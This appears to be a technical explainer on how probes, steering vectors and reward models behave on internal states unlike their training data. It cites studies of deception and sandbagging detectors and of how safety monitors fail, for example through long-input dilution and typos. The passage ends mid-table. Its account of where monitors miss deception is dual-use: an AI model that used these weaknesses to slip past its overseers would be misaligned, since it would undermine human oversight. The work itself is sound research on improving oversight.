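# Using probes, steering vectors and reward models on internal states unlike those they were fit on

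## What probes, steering vectors and reward models do, and what they must get right

Probes, steering vectors and reward models are tools for monitoring or changing what an AI model does. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an operator adds to those internal numbers to push the model toward a behaviour. A reward model is a separate model that scores outputs, usually by how much people would prefer them. Developers use the scores to train the model that wrote the outputs, known as the policy. Below, "control signal" means a probe score, a steering vector or a reward score.

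AI companies rely on such signals today. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check whether requests to Google's Gemini models seek help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath AI reviewers and investigators. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models toward what people prefer.

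Probes, steering vectors and reward models are all derived from one set of examples and then used on another. The two sets usually differ, and a tool that worked on the first can fail on the second without any visible sign.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand entries long in current models. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state, also called the activation, as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. A model therefore has one hidden state for each token at each layer.

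In the models discussed here, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The state at the third token of a prompt can carry information about three tokens at most, while the state at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt. The same word also has a different state when different text precedes it. One therefore has to know which layer and token a signal came from, and what came before that token.

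### The three formulas

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and s the score. The probe raises a flag when s exceeds a threshold τ. To find w and b, a developer collects texts with known labels, runs the model on them, records the hidden states at one layer, and adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two labels as well as they can. Each token in a text gets its own score, so the probe also needs an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one. The simplest rule is to take the mean over all tokens.

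The threshold, τ, is set after the weights are fit. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to score a separate set of harmless texts and set τ so that only a chosen share of their scores, say 1%, exceed it. A working probe therefore depends on two datasets, one for the weights and one for the threshold, and either can differ from the traffic the probe will be used on.

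The common recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour of interest, such as flattering the user. They make two copies of each question. One copy, x⁺, ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other, x⁻, ends with the other letter. They record the hidden state at that letter in both copies and average the differences over all N questions:

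v = (1/N) Σ ( h(x⁺) − h(x⁻) )

The two copies share every token but the last, so the subtraction removes most of what the question itself contributes. The contribution of the letters averages out too, provided the behaviour falls on A about as often as on B. To steer, the operator replaces the hidden state at the same layer with

h′ = h + αv

where the strength α sets how hard the push is, and a negative α pushes the other way. The vector v stays the same whatever h happens to be; Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, accordingly calls it a learned bias. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes separate symbols for the extraction position, the token where one computes v, and the injection position, the token where one adds it. The notation is worth adopting, because nothing in the arithmetic forces the two to match.

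A reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer on top, which turns a hidden state into a single number. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt x, an answer that a judge chose and an answer that the judge rejected. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard training loss from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests. With r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer is

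P = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the loss for one comparison is −log P. If the two scores are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, P is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the average loss, and so pushes chosen answers above rejected ones.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, and a reward score has no natural zero. Because both answers in a comparison share a prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a score of 1 on another. The loss also uses only the score computed from the hidden state at the final token of a finished answer. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*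 that standard training discards the model's outputs at every earlier token.

A reward model normally takes the policy's text as input and computes its own hidden states from it, whereas a probe takes the policy's hidden states directly. With both, the question is whether they still work on internal states unlike those they were fit on, but for a reward model the question also covers the texts it is given.

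### Fit states and use states

Fit states are the states, or inputs, from which someone derived a signal, and use states are those on which the signal later runs. None of the three formulas includes a check that the use states resemble the fit states. Any vector of the right length yields a score, and a steering vector can be added to any hidden state.

Suppose a developer fits a probe on short prompts, each either a harmful request or a harmless one, and has it flag any prompt whose mean token score is above 0. A user then pastes in code that contains a harmful request. Each of the request's 50 tokens scores 4, and every other token scores −1. If the whole prompt is 100 tokens long, the mean is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the prompt is 100,000 tokens long, the mean is about −0.998 and the same probe misses the same request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional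 Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, describe this dilution as the reason for using other aggregation rules on long inputs.

Panickssery and colleagues extract a steering vector at a single answer letter, where the model has just read "A" or "B", but add it at every token after the user's prompt, including mid-sentence in free-form answers. Whether the difference in activations between two answer letters means the same thing mid-sentence has to be tested, since it doesn't follow from the formula.

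A similar gap arises when someone uses a reward model to score a half-written answer, perhaps to drop unpromising drafts early. The model's extra layer outputs a score at any token, but the training loss compared scores only at the ends of finished answers, so nothing in training made the score halfway through track quality. Image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step raise the same problem, because a scorer fit on finished pictures has to score blurred ones.

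Such gaps come in two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but each still has the same correct label. The other kind is a changed relation, where the same state or score comes to mean something different. The two kinds need different remedies, and the next section covers how to tell them apart.

### Ranking, deciding and causing

A signal can "work" on new states by three standards, and it can meet any one of them while failing another.

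The standard that researchers report most often for probes is ranking, which they measure with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case, such as a harmful request, and S⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen negative one. The formula compares these scores without using a threshold. A value of 1 means every positive case scores higher than every negative one, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means negative cases tend to score higher.

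To decide whether to block a request or call in a human, an operator needs a threshold τ on the score. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that score above τ, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that score at or below it.

Scores can rank inputs well and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve around 0 and harmful ones a bell curve around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and 9% misses. If every score then rises by 1 because the new inputs are longer or in a different style, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises to 26%. Tehabsim and colleagues use the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate on new harmless inputs. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026)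 makes the same distinction between a probe's direction, which does the ranking, and its operating point.

Even without any shift, AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose one detector gives every harmful case a score of 5, 95% of harmless cases a 0 and the other 5% a 10. Its AUROC is 0.95, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms must set the threshold high enough to exclude the 10s, which also excludes every harmful case. A second detector scores 60% of harmful cases above every harmless one and the rest no differently from harmless cases. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it is better for this operator because it catches 60% of harmful cases with no false alarms.

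Tight limits of this kind are normal because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones, and a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

An error rate also depends on what counts as one case, and the person reviewing the alarms is affected by the rate per task. If a probe has ten independent chances to flag a harmless task, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao uses this calculation to argue that error rates per message do not determine error rates per task.

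The remaining standard is causal. Adding the vector to the hidden state should change the model's behaviour in the intended way. Sadeghi and Becker explain why a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily produce it. A good probe uses anything that makes its score more accurate, including numbers unrelated to the concept. Suppose that one number in the hidden state rises with the concept but also carries noise, and that a second number carries only that same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. Used as a steering vector, the same direction puts half its push into lowering the second number, which does not vary with the concept. The difference-of-means vector would change only the first number.

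Under textbook assumptions, the best linear separator is Σ⁻¹Δμ in Sadeghi and Becker's notation, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. This separator points in the same direction as Δμ only in special cases, such as when the states vary equally in every direction. Conversely, a difference of means can steer well but detect badly, because it ignores the noise that a probe would cancel.

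The effect of a push depends on the state that receives it, too. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure the expression of a concept by the total probability, q, that the model gives to tokens expressing it. They show that, for a small push, the change in q is a product of three factors:

- how strongly the later layers respond to movement in that direction from the current state
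- how much room the concept has, which equals √(q(1 − q)) and so vanishes when the concept is either nearly impossible or already certain
- how well the resulting changes in the output line up with the concept's tokens, expressed as a correlation

All three factors depend on the context. A correlation can be negative, and then the vector suppresses the concept it was built for.

Stronger steering also changes behavior other than the target, so a fair comparison of two vectors holds their side effects equal. Sadeghi and Becker do this by measuring how far each vector shifts the model's predictions on neutral sentences. The causal test for a reward model is whether training a policy on its scores improves the outputs, and ranking existing answers correctly does not establish this. Accurate detection also does not prove that intervening helps, and Gao treats the benefit of an intervention as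 a separate question.

### Why fit and use states so often differ

Developers often cannot avoid this problem by fitting each probe, steering vector or reward model on the states where it will be used, because those states are unavailable or unlabeled.

Harmful requests are too rare in real traffic to fill a training set, so developers create them. Cunningham and colleagues train on about 70,000 prompts written by other models. Half are attempts to get information on biological weapons, and half are harmless. In their cost estimates for real traffic, they treat the harmful share as negligible. The training data therefore differs from real traffic in who wrote the text and in how common harmful requests are.

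Deception is harder still, because examples of it are difficult to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. In strategic deception, a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. Researchers commonly substitute fictional scenarios that encourage the model to deceive. But a model that plays along may only be following instructions, and some prompts may change what the model takes to be true, so that an apparent lie is closer to an honest mistake. A probe fit on such examples could end up detecting role-play instead of deception.

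Long inputs pose a simpler problem, which is storing their hidden states. For a million-token prompt, with 4,000 numbers per hidden state and two bytes per number, the hidden states from a single layer take up 8 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that training on long inputs takes 22 times the resources of training on short ones, which is a good reason to fit on short prompts and hope the results transfer to long ones.

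Labels usually apply to complete outputs. A judge compares two complete answers, and a checker marks a final result right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the outcome reward model, which is trained with the final label copied onto every token of the answer. This gives the model a training target at each token, but it also labels sound steps in a failed solution "incorrect". Process reward models avoid this by using a label for each reasoning step, which a person or another model has to supply.

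## Comparing the states a signal was fit on with the states it will meet

The first step in building or judging a control signal is to write down how its fit states differ from its use states. This needs no labels, and it shows which tests are worth running later. Suppose a developer has fit a probe on short synthetic prompts and now wants to run it on an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. The comparison might look like this:

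| | Fit states | Use states |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | last token of the user's message | every token the agent writes |
| Length | up to 500 tokens | up to 100,000 tokens |
| Who wrote the text | another model, on request | users, websites and the agent itself |
| Finished or unfinished | complete messages | sentences still in progress |
| Noise level | clean spelling | typos, pasted logs |
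| Earlier interventions | none | a steering vector added at an earlier layer |
| Model version | the original model | the same model after further fine-tuning |

The signal can fail on any row that differs, and success on one row is weak evidence of success on another. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, varied one row at a time. They had a model judge whether programs were correct, then tried to predict which of its verdicts to trust. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict beat the model's own confidence by 0.11 AUROC when nothing changed between fitting and testing. The lead was still 0.09 when they moved the probe to another programming language but kept the same pool of problems. The probe did not consistently beat the model's confidence when they switched from algorithm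 puzzles to practical library tasks, or when they used a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

To compare a new model version with the old one, the developer can run identical texts through both, so that any difference in the states comes from the model and not from the inputs. For length, Kramár and colleagues point out that long and multi-turn inputs are hard for language models themselves, so it is not very surprising that probes on their hidden states struggle there too. The comparison also goes out of date, because the states a probe meets in use will change as users' prompts change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies how the prompts users send after deployment differ from those used in fine-tuning.

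### Covariate shift, changed relation and overlap

Covariate shift changes only p(h), how often a hidden state h occurs. A changed relation alters p(y | h), the probability of label y given that state, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this concept shift. The two sets overlap if every state that can occur in use could also have occurred in the fit set.

Reweighting can repair covariate shift when there is overlap. Each fit example gets an importance weight

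w(h) = p_use(h) / p_fit(h)

and the developer refits the signal with each example's loss multiplied by its weight. On average, the weighted loss on fit states equals the ordinary loss on use states. Say 900 of 1,000 fit prompts are short and 100 are long, while half the prompts in use are long. A short prompt then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a long one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Weighting the examples makes the fit noisier, because a few of them carry much of the total weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 here, so the 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

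The weights matter most when the probe is too simple to be right everywhere, so that fitting some states better means fitting others worse. Given enough data, a probe that could represent the correct rule for both short and long prompts would not need them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the same weights to reward models, as a later section discusses.

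Reweighting doesn't help when the relation between states and labels has changed (concept shift), because it doesn't correct labels that are now wrong. The developer needs new labels that reflect what the states mean in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) likewise notes that concept shift may require relearning the task from new examples.

Without overlap between the two sets of states, only new data will help. If the fit set had contained no long prompts, the weight for a long prompt would have had zero in its denominator, and no weighting of short prompts could have replaced the missing ones. The fit set also could not have shown whether the relation had changed for long prompts.

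The written comparison should also include the share of positive cases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses "label shift" for a change in that share when the states within each class stay the same. Under label shift, a probe's false-alarm and miss rates do not change, but its score will be wrong if a developer has been reading it as a probability of harm.

### A worked example with two features

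A made-up probe with two features shows how these cases differ. The label y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and the two are equally common. The probe's score is x₁ + x₂, and it flags anything above 0. In the fit states, x₁ = y and x₂ = 2y. In use, x₁ still equals y, but the relationship between x₂ and y changes.

| | Positive case (x₁, x₂) | Score | Negative case (x₁, x₂) | Score | AUROC |
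|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit states | (1, 2) | 3 | (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Use, with x₂ stuck at 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Use, with x₂ = −2y | (1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 |

With x₂ fixed at 2, the probe ranks every positive case above every negative one, but it flags all the negatives too. Raising the threshold to 2 corrects all of these errors. The developer can discover the problem without labelled positives, because a handful of use states known to be harmless would all score 1.

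With x₂ = −2y, the probe misses every positive case and flags every negative one, and no threshold helps. Reversing the sign of the score would work on these states but ruin the probe on the original ones, and without labels the developer would have no reason to try it. A later section describes a similar reversal that happens during a conversation.

Reweighting cannot help with the reversal either. The fit set contains only the states (1, 2) and (−1, −2), while only (1, −2) and (−1, 2) occur in use. Both fit states therefore get a weight of zero, which makes the weighted loss zero for every probe.

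Yet the rule y = x₁ holds in every row of the table. Each state has kept its correct label, so this is covariate shift without overlap in the states. But the relation between score and label has changed, since a positive score used to indicate a positive case and now indicates a negative one. Someone who logs only the scores therefore cannot tell whether the states have shifted or their correct labels have changed.

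The fit data gave no reason to prefer x₁, because the rules "x₁ is positive", "x₂ is positive" and "the sum is positive" all classify the fit states perfectly. Standard training would give x₂ even more weight than this probe does, because x₂ separates the classes by a wider gap. The linear boundary with the largest margin gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. If the developer adds labelled examples of the two new states, the largest-margin boundary uses x₁ alone.

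The same diagnostic problem arises with real hidden states. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's output is correct. Correct and incorrect outputs were partly separable when the probe was fit on the same data, less so when that dataset was left out of the fit, and hardly at all when the probe was fit on a different task. Probes fit and tested within each dataset still worked well, so the states still contained information about correctness. The paper concludes that the relation between states and correctness appears to change, most of all for long outputs.

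That may be right, but we would see the same evidence in the two-feature example. A new probe fit only on the reversed states would score perfectly, even though the relation between state and label never changed. Either way, the remedy is to collect labelled examples from the setting where the probe is used.

### Checks that need no labels

Labels for the states that arise in use are often slow or expensive to get. Several checks need only an unlabeled sample of these states, and they can show where labels would be most useful.

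One way to compare the states a signal was fit on with the states it will meet in use is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The developer labels every fit state 0 and every use state 1, trains on part of the data and measures AUROC on the rest. A result near 0.5 means that this classifier found no difference. Reading the examples it classifies most confidently often shows what the difference is. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that classifiers of this sort helped to characterise a shift and to judge whether it was harmful. Their best method for detecting a shift, however, was a statistical test on features from a pretrained classifier.

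A classifier trained to tell fit states from use states must be scored on held-out data, because with more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups. As a control, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) split one set of harmless examples at random into 300 "fit" and 200 "use" examples, so there was no shift to find. With 768 numbers per example, the classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its held-out AUROC was 0.53, about chance. Anyone who finds a large difference should run the same control, fit states against fit states, before believing it.

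The same classifier can supply importance weights, because its odds that a state comes from use are proportional to p_use / p_fit. Leong tried this with four safety classifiers, limiting the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four, the fit-versus-use classifier separated the two sets perfectly. It gave every fit example almost no chance of coming from use, so all 300 weights were set to 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, yet they gave an effective sample size of the full 300, which would normally be a good sign.

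Leong then compressed the embeddings to the 32 directions along which they varied most, which made the weights useful again on one type of shift. The weights fed a procedure that outputs a set of possible labels and is meant to include the true label 90% of the time. Before compression, the set included the true label 56% of the time for the classifier Llama Guard and 69% for ShieldGemma. After compression, it did so about 89% of the time for both. These figures should be read with caution because every calibration example was harmless and every example after the shift was harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Compression can also discard the direction a probe depends on, because it keeps only the directions with the most variation.

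Another check measures how far each use state lies from the fit states. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the fit states and Σ their covariance. Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for more in a direction where the fit states hardly vary. Researchers at EleutherAI tested this on versions of Mistral 7B that they had trained to answer accurately when one set of names appeared in the prompt and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when another set did. They computed μ and Σ from easy questions answered accurately, then used the distance to pick out the unreliable mode on hard questions with unfamiliar names. The average AUROC was 0.87. Their best method, which also used statistics from the test questions, reached 0.94.

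A large distance from the fitting states may have a trivial cause, such as position in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scores an agent's run by how far its most distant step is from the steps of successful runs. The decisive error in its data tends to come near the end of the run, so simple position-based baselines can use the same pattern. Before treating distance as a warning about content, a developer should check whether token position or length would have flagged the same states.

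The quickest check compares the mean and norm (vector length) of the new states with those of the fit set. In the two-feature example, the mean of x₂ moves from 0 to 2 when x₂ gets stuck, which is easy to spot. In the reversed case, the means, the norms and the spread of each feature exactly match the fit set, and only the correlation between x₁ and x₂ changes, from +1 to −1.

Ordinary typos cause a shift that comparing norms would miss. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a single wrong letter rotated the hidden state at the affected token by an average of 43° to 56° in three models, while barely changing its norm. By comparison, the hidden states at the final tokens of two different prompts were about 35° apart in one of those models.

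### Rescaling with the new data's own statistics

Many probes work on standardised features. The developer subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from the fit states. If the use states have a different mean or spread, the developer might recompute both from the use states. This seems to be the right repair when x₂ is stuck at 2. Subtracting the new means turns the scores of 3 and 1 into +1 and −1, so the old threshold of 0 works again.

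That success depends on positives and negatives being equally common. If 99% of the use states are negative, the mean of x₁ in use is −0.98. After subtraction, negatives score −0.02 and positives score 1.98. The ranking is still perfect, but the negatives are now just below the threshold, and a little noise would push about half of them over it. A batch of only positives and a batch of only negatives become indistinguishable once each is centred on its own mean.

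Recentring hidden states carries a serious risk of erasing the signal, because the difference in class means can be most of it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes that detect hallucination (a model making things up), using paired examples from three models of about 7 billion parameters. Removing the single direction that joined the two class means reduced detection to chance. The mean of a new batch may move along that direction because of a harmless change of style or a real increase in hallucination, and recentring would erase either shift.

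Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much the choice of statistics matters. They trained small neural-network probes to detect lies that four language models were instructed to tell, then applied the probes without refitting to other kinds of lies, including denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intent, giving such a user a different answer, and misdescribing oneself. They scored each probe twice, once with its inputs scaled by the mean and standard deviation of the training data (the "source scaler") and once with those of the new data (the "own scaler").

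On the lies about oneself, the two versions' average AUROCs differed by at most 0.014. On the other three test sets, one of them a subset of another, the averages differed by up to 0.03 to 0.04, and the gap for a single model reached 0.11. Changing the type of lie lowered AUROC much more. With the most data and the fullest access to the model, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types. Differences in scale can account for only a small part of that drop. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much rescaling would change false alarms at a fixed threshold.

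### Why a difference is not a failure, and no difference is not safety

If a use state differs from a fit state by Δ, a linear probe with weights w changes its score by w · Δ, so a difference orthogonal to w doesn't change the score. A classifier trained to distinguish fit states from use states could therefore reach an AUROC of 1 by detecting the language of the text, even if the probe's scores were the same on both.

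The same shift can also degrade one probe and barely affect another. David and colleagues added about three typing errors to each message and tested probes for malicious prompts. For a probe that used only the last token of the message, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Probes that pooled several tokens lost less than one percentage point. The errors clustered near the end of the message, close to the one token the first probe used. When David and colleagues instead put a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17 points, more than the single-token probe did.

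In EleutherAI's experiment, plots of the hidden states showed hard questions about city populations separated from easy ones, and the distance detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.988. The plots for a sentiment task showed no separation, yet the detectors could not reliably tell the two modes apart. The plots cover only a few summary dimensions, and the signal on the sentiment task may have been weak from the start. Either way, the absence of a visible shift did not indicate whether the detectors worked.

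Monitors that track a classifier's scores have the same limitation. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of recent scores with a stored reference and raises an alarm when the gap is large. Varied but harmless traffic changed the scores enough to raise its false-alarm rate 5.4-fold, until Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

A more relevant question is whether the shift affects cases that the fit data left undecided. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor on this idea. The monitor generates many alternative versions of a classifier that are all plausible given the training data, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the original on new inputs. It raises an alarm if that disagreement rate exceeds nearly all the rates measured on held-out data from the original source. In the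 two-feature example, a probe on x₁ and a probe on x₂ agree on every fit state. They disagree on every negative case once x₂ is stuck at 2, and on every case once x₂ is reversed. A shift in a third feature that neither probe uses would cause no disagreement, so it would not trigger the alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the monitor on patient records and images, so its value for language-model hidden states is unproven. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. If all the plausible classifiers are wrong in the same way, they will not disagree.

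Checks that use no labels cannot rule out a change in the relation between states and labels. If a company forbids a type of request it used to allow, the texts and their hidden states stay the same and only the correct labels change. Random samples can also miss rare cases. If one in 1,000 of the states met in use is of a kind the fit set lacked, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A developer who can label only a few states should therefore label some that look most unlike the fit set or for which plausible probes give different results, and a random sample of the rest. A later section explains how to use those labels to test transfer.

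## Choosing the examples on which a probe is fit

Developers often cannot change the states a probe is used on, but they can change the examples it is fit on. Researchers have shown how much this choice matters in lie detection by repeatedly fitting probes on one dataset and testing them on others.

Most of this work defines a lie as a statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. The label depends on the model's belief as well as its words. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Verified examples of spontaneous lying are scarce, so researchers have to produce lies themselves, and a probe can score well by detecting traces of the method they used.

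### How researchers produce examples of lying

The standard method uses instruction pairs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) insert a plain fact, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's reply to two system prompts. One prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". They discard the last five tokens of the reply, so the remaining text might be "The blue whale is the", which stops before the word that makes the sentence true or false. They fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict from the hidden states which prompt preceded the reply.

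The reply is identical in both copies, so a probe can't use its wording to tell them apart. But the probe can succeed by detecting that someone asked the model to play a role. Natarajan and colleagues fit 2,000 such probes, varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance and the facts 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of the reply. Probes that picked up traces of the prompt's wording would produce the same split, so the result doesn't settle whether the probes capture intent. It does suggest that working on the prompts helps more than collecting more facts.

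The probe fit on the default prompts also flagged harmless fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX's software. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe fit on prompts asking for outright lies did not.

In role-play examples, the model plays a character who lies. *Rift* (2026) fit a probe on role-played lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference. Testing on new topics cannot rule this out, because the prompt template stays the same. A stricter test would use lies elicited in another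 way.

A third method uses true and false statements that someone else wrote. These are easy to label, but the label describes the text, not the speaker's honesty. A probe fit on them can also respond to the form of the sentences. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such probes misclassified negated versions of the same statements.

A probe can also use authorship as a shortcut. Suppose a developer cannot get a model to lie, so they pair the model's honest answers with lies that another model wrote. The honest text is then on-policy and the dishonest text off-policy, and a probe can separate them by detecting whether the text is typical of the first model.

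### Transfer between kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes across several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. They built sets of true and false statements that were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (facts within a story) or ethical, and added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In "expectation-inverted" lying, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true statement counts as the lie.

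Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the domain they were fit on. Probes fit on any one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe fit on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

One simple explanation for that 0.28 is the reversed labels. The positive cases are false statements in the five ordinary domains but true statements in the inverted one. A probe that learned to flag true statements in the inverted domain would also flag them in the ordinary domains, where they are the negative cases. If it detected literal truth perfectly and used nothing else, its AUROC there would be 0.

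When Ying and colleagues fit one linear probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. A probe using only a direction for literal truth could not do this, because the direction's weight would need one sign in the ordinary domains and the opposite sign in the inverted one. Adding a direction that detects the "dishonest person" prompt would not help, because it would raise or lower all the scores in the inverted domain together, leaving their order unchanged. The hidden states must therefore also contain directions that vary with truth differently in the two contexts.

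Poor transfer between two domains therefore does not show that they lack a shared direction. The probe may not have used that direction because nothing in the fit data favored it, as with x₁ in the two-feature example.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fit a probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The probe's AUROC was 0.606. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play states varied most and used labelled sandbagging examples to search for a small subset that worked better. The probe's weights still came only from role-play data. With about 14 directions, AUROC on held-out sandbagging examples rose to 0.832. On reports that conceal insider trading, it rose from 0.706 to 0.929.

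A developer without labels from the new domain cannot run that search. Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model read the role-play examples at each direction's extremes and select the directions that seemed most general. This raised AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. Useful directions existed in both cases, but they were much harder to identify from the fit data alone.

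Ying and colleagues fit their pooled probe on examples from every domain in the test, so its success does not show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie. The probe may also combine several directions that each work in only some domains. After removing the directions that worked broadly, Ying and colleagues still found some that worked in a single domain and scored near chance elsewhere. Transfer between domains also depends on the model version. Probes fit on four of the five kinds of truth, all but the ethical one, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

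### Lies that probes fit on instructed lies miss

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether lie detectors work on several kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 honest and dishonest replies written by four open-weight models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes fit on instruction pairs do little better than chance on most of these datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

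Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) show in *Beyond Liars' Bench* how much the results vary. They fit probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on the benchmark's usual training examples plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive replies. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic regression probe 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe that was fit on the same kind of lie it is tested on and reads the hidden state after a follow-up question about deception.

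| What the model lies about | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth | Fit on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 at both depths |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep this secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 at both depths |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
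| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

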